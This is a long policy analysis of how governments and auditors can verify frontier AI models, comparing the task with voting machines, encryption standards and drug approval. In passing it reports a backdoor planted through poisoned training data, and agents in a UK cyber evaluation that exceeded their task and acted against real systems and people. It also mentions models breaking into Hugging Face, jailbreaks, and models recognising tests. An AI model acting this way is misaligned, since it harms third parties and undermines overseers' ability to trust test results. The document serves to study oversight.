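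A good score on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user who tries to get round its safeguards. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as users planning violence and tested ten chatbots. The chatbots gave usable help about 75 per cent of the time on average, but Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A few months later, Claude was among the four platforms that gave GAO a plan. The two teams used different prompts and probably different versions of Claude, so the results do not contradict each other.

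GAO did this without any control right over the four companies, since anyone can open an account. Specialist testers with more access have also found weaknesses, as the British institute did in Fable 5 before the model launched. But when such a team finds nothing, the government learns only that those testers could not find a weakness in the time they had.

### Security of the model's files

A government may want to know whether anyone has altered a model's weights, and whether anyone could steal them. Officials can easily check for alterations by comparing digital fingerprints, as they do with voting software. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original, but the original may already contain a fault.

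Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute demonstrated one such fault in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included malicious documents. At every size, about 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when given a secret phrase. Nobody knows whether so few documents would work on much larger models or produce more dangerous behaviour. A model with such a backdoor would still pass a fingerprint check.

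A government can check the risk of theft by auditing the developer's controls, as the Pentagon planned to do with its contractors, or by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and any one exercise is likely to try only some of them. Developers seldom publish detailed results because these would help thieves, so outsiders have little basis for comparing companies.

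### Behaviour that nobody has tested

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They cannot yet guarantee that these agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI saw this in its own testing when it gave agents the internet access a real attacker would have, to make a cyberattack evaluation realistic. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task, using that access against real systems and taking sustained action against real people.

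AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. The incident shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in other tasks. It also limited the work of one of the best-equipped government testers for weeks.

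### Why a voting machine is easier to verify

Voting machines took years to certify, yet they are in some ways much simpler to verify than an AI model. The rules fix which votes the machine must count on any marked ballot, so a tester can treat any other count as a fault. Nobody can write a specification that complete for a model that has to respond to whatever people type. A developer can specify the right answer to a question about a tax deadline, but people will disagree about how much detail to give a chemistry student who asks about explosives.

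Certified voting software also stays the same until officials approve a new version, but a developer that serves a model over the internet can change the model or its safeguards at any time. Anthropic retrained part of Fable 5's safeguards within weeks of the launch, so earlier attack results apply to a somewhat different product. A government can avoid this by running a fixed copy on its own network, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but it will have to test again when it wants a newer model.

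The remaining difficulty is that rare failures are statistically hard to rule out. If a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If a tester runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

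The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 situations each worded 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the tester has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 per cent.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose that 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that the testers left out, and the model fails on half of them. The true failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, five times the bound, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal it. Election auditors avoid this problem because the ballots already exist and they can sample from all of them. Nobody can randomly sample the requests that a model will receive next year, and an attacker will deliberately choose unusual ones. Recent models also often recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour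 in use.

### The government institutes

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that staff have left.

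The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

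Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders have little evidence to settle this, because the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The centre still publishes methods, such as its draft guidance on uplift, but a buyer cannot learn from them whether a given model is safe.

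AISI has more money and tests models before release. It still depends on developers for early access, and it too is filling gaps in its methods. In October it issued technical guidance on problems in training and evaluating frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

### Assessors inside the companies

Private assessors now see things that government testers usually do not. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results. Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive information, but METR may disclose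 that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an unpaid assessment published in November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even with this access, METR could not narrow the answer much. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a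 figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can check even less. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, but the public, and any government that relies on the published version, must trust METR's judgement.

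In September, the commentator SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has contradicted Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

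The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but no regulator has to act on it. A board chaired by a GCHQ official oversaw the Banbury centre, where specialists examined Huawei's code, and British operators could lose permission to use equipment that the centre could not vouch for. METR is financially more independent, though, because Huawei paid the Banbury specialists.

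### What AI makes cheaper to check

AI has greatly reduced the work that some kinds of verification take. When a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author. Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of work. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, follows its specification, and they spent about 20 person-years on the proof and the tools for it. Models can now write many such proofs, including those behind Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography.

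Models can also search ordinary code for faults. A state that wanted to repeat Ohio's 2007 review of voting machines could have a model read the source code and have people confirm what it found. Confirming the findings is fairly easy because people can try each reported attack. The state would still need the manufacturer to hand over the right code.

These methods do not show how an AI model will behave. A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one for "does not help terrorists" or "gives balanced answers". Most of a model's behaviour also comes from numbers called weights, not from instructions that a programmer wrote. Somebody could prove that the surrounding code multiplies the weights correctly and still not know what the model will tell a user.

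AI can lower the cost of testing by writing test questions, attacking safeguards and grading answers in large numbers. This will uncover more failures, but the grading can be wrong. In the DualChem study, models often rated the danger of a question differently from experts, and they usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially harmful. An agency that lets a model grade such answers should therefore have experts recheck a random sample. If they recheck 300 grades and find no mistakes, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the grader's error rate, again only for answers like those in the sample.

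## What the earlier cases predict for AI assurance

A government can check an AI model's skill at a defined task within weeks, but it may never be able to check how the model will behave in every situation. Verification lags varied just as widely in the earlier cases. Those that have fully closed lasted from three months to 26 years:

| Product and property | Start of the right | First working check | Lag | What closed the gap |
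|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment: whether reviewers had the right code | November 2010 | 2019, for eight builds | 9 years | Specialists matched the source code to the released software |
| US voting machines: conformity to federal guidelines | January 2006 | February 2009 | 3 years | The first federal certificate |
| DES: soundness of the secret tables | January 1977 | About 1990 | 13 years | Outside cryptographers published the attack that the tables resist |
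| Clipper: reliability of the government's access | February 1994 | May 1994 | 3 months | An outside researcher experimented with the hardware |
| Dual_EC_DRBG: room for a trap door | 2006 | 2007 | 1 year | Two Microsoft researchers analysed the published design |
| Elliptic curves: origin of the seeds | 2000 | October 2026 | 26 years | An AI company's model reconstructed them |
| Defence contractors: network security | End of 2017 | 2019, for nine firms | 1.5 years; almost 9 so far for most firms | An Inspector General's audit |
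| F-35: fitness for combat | 2006 (start of production) | September 2023 | 17 years | Operational tests, partly in a simulator |
| Colorado elections: correctness of results | 2009 | November 2017 | 8 years | The first risk-limiting audit |
| US medicines already on sale in 1962: effectiveness | October 1962 | Drug by drug | Up to 64 years so far | An outside review, then FDA proceedings |

The longest closed lag is about a hundred times the shortest, so an average would not help predict how long a government will need to check an AI model. The cases are a better guide to the order of events and to who will do the checking. In all four encryption cases, for example, someone outside the government closed the lag.

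Even these modest predictions rest on a biased sample, because most of the cases are well known for having gone wrong. If only one control right in five were followed by a long lag, but those cases were ten times as likely as others to attract an inquiry or a book, about seven in ten of the known cases would have a long lag. The cases also overlap, since the NSA was involved in all four encryption standards and the Pentagon was the buyer in two other cases. They can show how a delay arises, but they can't be used to estimate how common delays are.

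Several cases count against the pattern. The Pentagon never obtained many of the rights it needed to the F-35's technical data. Monitoring stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests although no test-ban treaty was in force. Britain examined Huawei's software for years before it excluded the company. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before they sell it. The pattern seems to hold mainly when a government can easily impose a right, the property it wants to verify is hard to observe in use, and buyers want the product urgently. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, meet these conditions.

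### Six predictions

Illinois will provide some of the clearest tests of these predictions. In July 2026 it became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Probably about a dozen companies meet both conditions.

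The percentages below are judgements, because ten hand-picked cases cannot yield a calculated probability.

| Prediction | It fails if | Chance of coming true | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own statements come first | Before the end of 2027, Illinois, California, the US government or the EU makes passing an outside test a condition of releasing a frontier model | 90% | Has begun |
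| Outside audits slip while the legal duty stays | Every developer covered by the Illinois law completes an independent audit by the end of 2028 | 55% | Too early to tell |
| Audits of compliance stand in for evidence of safety | Most Illinois audit results published by the end of 2028 include the auditor's own tests of a model | 65% | Has begun in the wording of laws |
| Outsiders find the main defects | Developers and official testers find most of the defects that cause a frontier model's restriction or withdrawal by the end of 2027 | 60% | One case in favour |
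| Governments suspend models on thin evidence or not at all | Before the end of 2027, a government suspends, recalls or excludes a frontier model and publishes test results to justify it | 80% | Has begun |
| Agencies keep faulty systems because replacing them is hard | No US federal audit reports such a case by the end of 2028 | 60% | Mixed |

#### Developers' own statements

A government can demand a signed statement immediately, without a laboratory or trained staff. Until the audits start under the Illinois law, the state will rely mostly on developers' own safety plans and incident reports. California and New York also regulate large developers, but neither requires an annual outside audit. At the federal level, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to police themselves (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

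#### Too few auditors

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". California has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement starts, to decide who qualifies as an independent verifier of AI. An auditor who waits for California's criteria before hiring staff will be late for the first Illinois audits.

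The Pentagon suspended most of its planned outside assessments in similar circumstances, but it had about 76,600 firms to check. METR's recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks. If a full audit took ten times as much work, auditing a dozen companies would take about 70 specialists working full time for a year. That is a lot for a new profession, but not impossible. The shortage may therefore lead to shallow audits instead of a postponement, which is why this prediction has the lowest probability.

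#### Compliance in place of safety

It is much easier for an auditor to determine whether a developer followed its written plan than whether its model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance. California defines an AI audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of California's bill also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that provision.

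A developer could pass the audit by following a weak plan exactly, just as products containing Dual_EC_DRBG passed federal validation. The Illinois law sets publication requirements for audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the public should at least be able to see what the auditors examined.

#### Defects found by outsiders

Outsiders can publish what they find and may gain from finding it. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 export order. But British government testers had already found another, and OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed their models' break-ins. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it, which voting machine makers could not do, so it may find more of its own defects. If no developer or government restricts a model over a defect by the end of 2027, this prediction will remain untested.

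#### Suspension without evidence

An official who distrusts a model but has no agreed test for it can act on suspicion or do nothing, and either is easier than gathering evidence. The Commerce Department has apparently published no evaluation to support its export order, and the Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able to recall large models since August 2026 and has not yet done so. It would be encouraging if a government proved this prediction wrong by publishing good test results with its decision.

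#### Systems that stay

The evidence for the last prediction is the most mixed. Anthropic switched off two models for all users within hours of the export order. In June 2026, three months after formally excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon said it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude. Voting machines and fighter aircraft stay in service much longer after somebody finds a fault.

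However, the Pentagon had other suppliers and a political reason to hurry. An agency that has a smaller budget and finds a less embarrassing fault in a model may prefer to add a human check and keep using it, especially if the agency has built other software around the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it.

### Amodei's plan for testing and blocking models

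On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal rules that would come closer to drug approval than any American AI law so far. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable and instead sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

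- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government can block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
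- Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

A government can require a model to be tested without requiring it to pass. The second principle seems to let a model go ahead unless the government blocks it. The American drug law of 1938 worked this way until Congress moved the burden of proof to manufacturers in 1962.

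The burden of proof matters most for loss of control, where the tests are weakest. If the government bears the burden, it will rarely be able to prove that a model is dangerous, but a developer who bears it may never be able to prove that a model is safe. Congress could require a passing result where the tests are good, as they are for skill at cyberattacks, and use the other measures for the rest.

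Waiting is more practical for AI than it was for telephone networks or fighters, since customers can keep using the previous model. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 77 days, so an evaluator could answer one substantial question during such a wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which is too short for such an assessment. It has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended.

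Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for deciding when to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June export order, which applied to his own company, is a good example of what such a process would prevent.

The plan also needs testers. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. At that price, the centre's annual budget would pay for the computing in 25 investigations, with nothing left for staff. If Congress grants the power to block models without more money for testing, it will repeat the order of events under the Help America Vote Act.

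Congress may not act soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

#### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan an obvious example of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

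The cost argument depends on which companies the rules cover. If an audit costs $5 million, that is 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half for a start-up that earns $10 million. Under a threshold like Illinois's, the start-up would not need the audit. Amodei's principles are also about frontier models, so they may not apply to most of the small models Sacks has in mind. Legislators would still have to decide whether a firm that customises a frontier model counts as its developer. Exempting small models also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

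Anthropic does have a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject by noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could help the leader stay ahead. But a waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it would want to use the strongest model in research.

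Two other parts of the plan do not look like an attempt to get protection. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for a single federal standard and immunity from suits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both of Amodei's proposals, although he considers Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate.

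The danger of capture is probably greater later, when details such as who writes the tests and who licenses the testers are settled. The people with the most relevant knowledge often work for the companies, as in the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act.

### State laws that create verifiers

California has tried to create AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which must be able to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for removing a designation, for reasons such as a conflict of interest or misleading audit reports.

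A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

California's approach resembles that of the nuclear test ban, where seismologists built a monitoring network without waiting for a legal ban. But governments paid for that network, while SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire verifiers, and a verifier without customers will not train many people. A developer's main incentive to hire one may be that if somebody sues over harm from its AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

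BSA, the software association, opposed the bill because auditing methods are still immature, and argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks. It also objected that the bill would not require verifiers to have a minimum amount of experience or independent validation of their methods. These gaps are real, and a state designation could make a poor auditor look competent. But methods mature through practice, and outside assessors would get little of it under BSA's alternative, in which companies assess their own systems. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which might have to pay for audits if they could not assess themselves.

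Illinois's audit requirement gives auditors the customers they lack in California. California's law also requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for similar requirements, so a company might satisfy both states with one audit. However, the penalties in Illinois look too small to ensure compliance. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer that skipped it would still save $4 million after paying the maximum fine for a first violation, unless officials counted several violations. Large developers may comply anyway to protect their reputations.

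California could strengthen demand for outside audits as a buyer. Its agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude tools, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). If the state bought only models with a recent outside audit, developers would have a reason to pay for one before the sale. California could set up this pre-adoption gate without regulating the whole industry.

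### Grading how thorough an audit is

A law that simply requires an "independent audit" could cover a few weeks of questions to a chatbot or several years inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels to distinguish them. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026:

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | When feasible |
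|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
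| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Very little, in principle | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. British reviewers of Huawei's equipment took nine years to confirm a similar match. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

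Someone other than the audited company must pay for an audit at level 3 or above. California lets a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment does not depend on the result, so an audit funded that way cannot exceed level 2. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, which is one way around this problem, though they are a panel of advisers rather than full-time auditors.

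The levels would make the third prediction less likely to come true, because a buyer could see how little a basic audit covers. They do not define safety. An auditor with complete access for years could establish that a company told the truth about its tests and still not know whether those tests predict how the model will behave. The levels also do not keep an unaudited model off the market unless a legislature or a buyer adds that rule. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about the readiness dates in particular, although the paper openly describes how much the lower levels miss.

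### How AI differs from the earlier cases

#### Speed

Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. A voting machine certificate that came three years late could still be useful, but a check of an AI model that took three years would probably describe a product that hardly anybody still used. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

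Legislatures have the same problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares their slowness to that of Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A statute that names particular tests will soon be out of date, so legislatures would do better to specify who must be satisfied and let an agency choose the tests.

One advantage of fast replacement is that a poor model is unlikely to stay in use for a decade. An agency can also rerun an automated test on a new version at little cost.

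#### Few suppliers

The shortage of auditors is much easier to solve than the Pentagon's shortage of assessors because there are few frontier developers. A dozen companies with large revenues can pay for thorough audits, and one agency could keep track of every company.

An auditor with few possible clients risks losing much of its income if it offends one. If it has five clients of equal size, losing one costs it a fifth of its income. Developers can also bargain over access when a government depends on their models, much as the Pentagon depended on a single supplier for the F-35. Public funding for audits would make auditors less dependent on their clients, and keeping a second supplier would weaken developers' bargaining position.

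Concentration also produces skilled rivals. Like the designers in the AES competition, AI companies gain when somebody finds a fault in a competitor's product, and they can attack any model that is open to the public. They are less suited to inspecting unreleased models, because the developer would have to show them its trade secrets.

#### AI as a checker

The METR investigation of OpenAI's models shows both the promise and the difficulty of using AI to check AI. An AI model did part of the work, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for both the model and free computing credits. The model also came from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack.

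Closely related models may overlook the same faults. If two models each miss 10 per cent of faults, together they miss only 1 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent when they always miss the same ones. An assessor should therefore use models from several developers where possible, and test them on faults that people have planted.

People can test an attack that an AI checker reports by trying it, but they have no comparable test for its opinion that another model is trustworthy. AI will therefore probably shorten the lag between control and verification for flaws in code long before it shortens the lag for the behaviour of AI models. People with no official role will be able to use the same tools.
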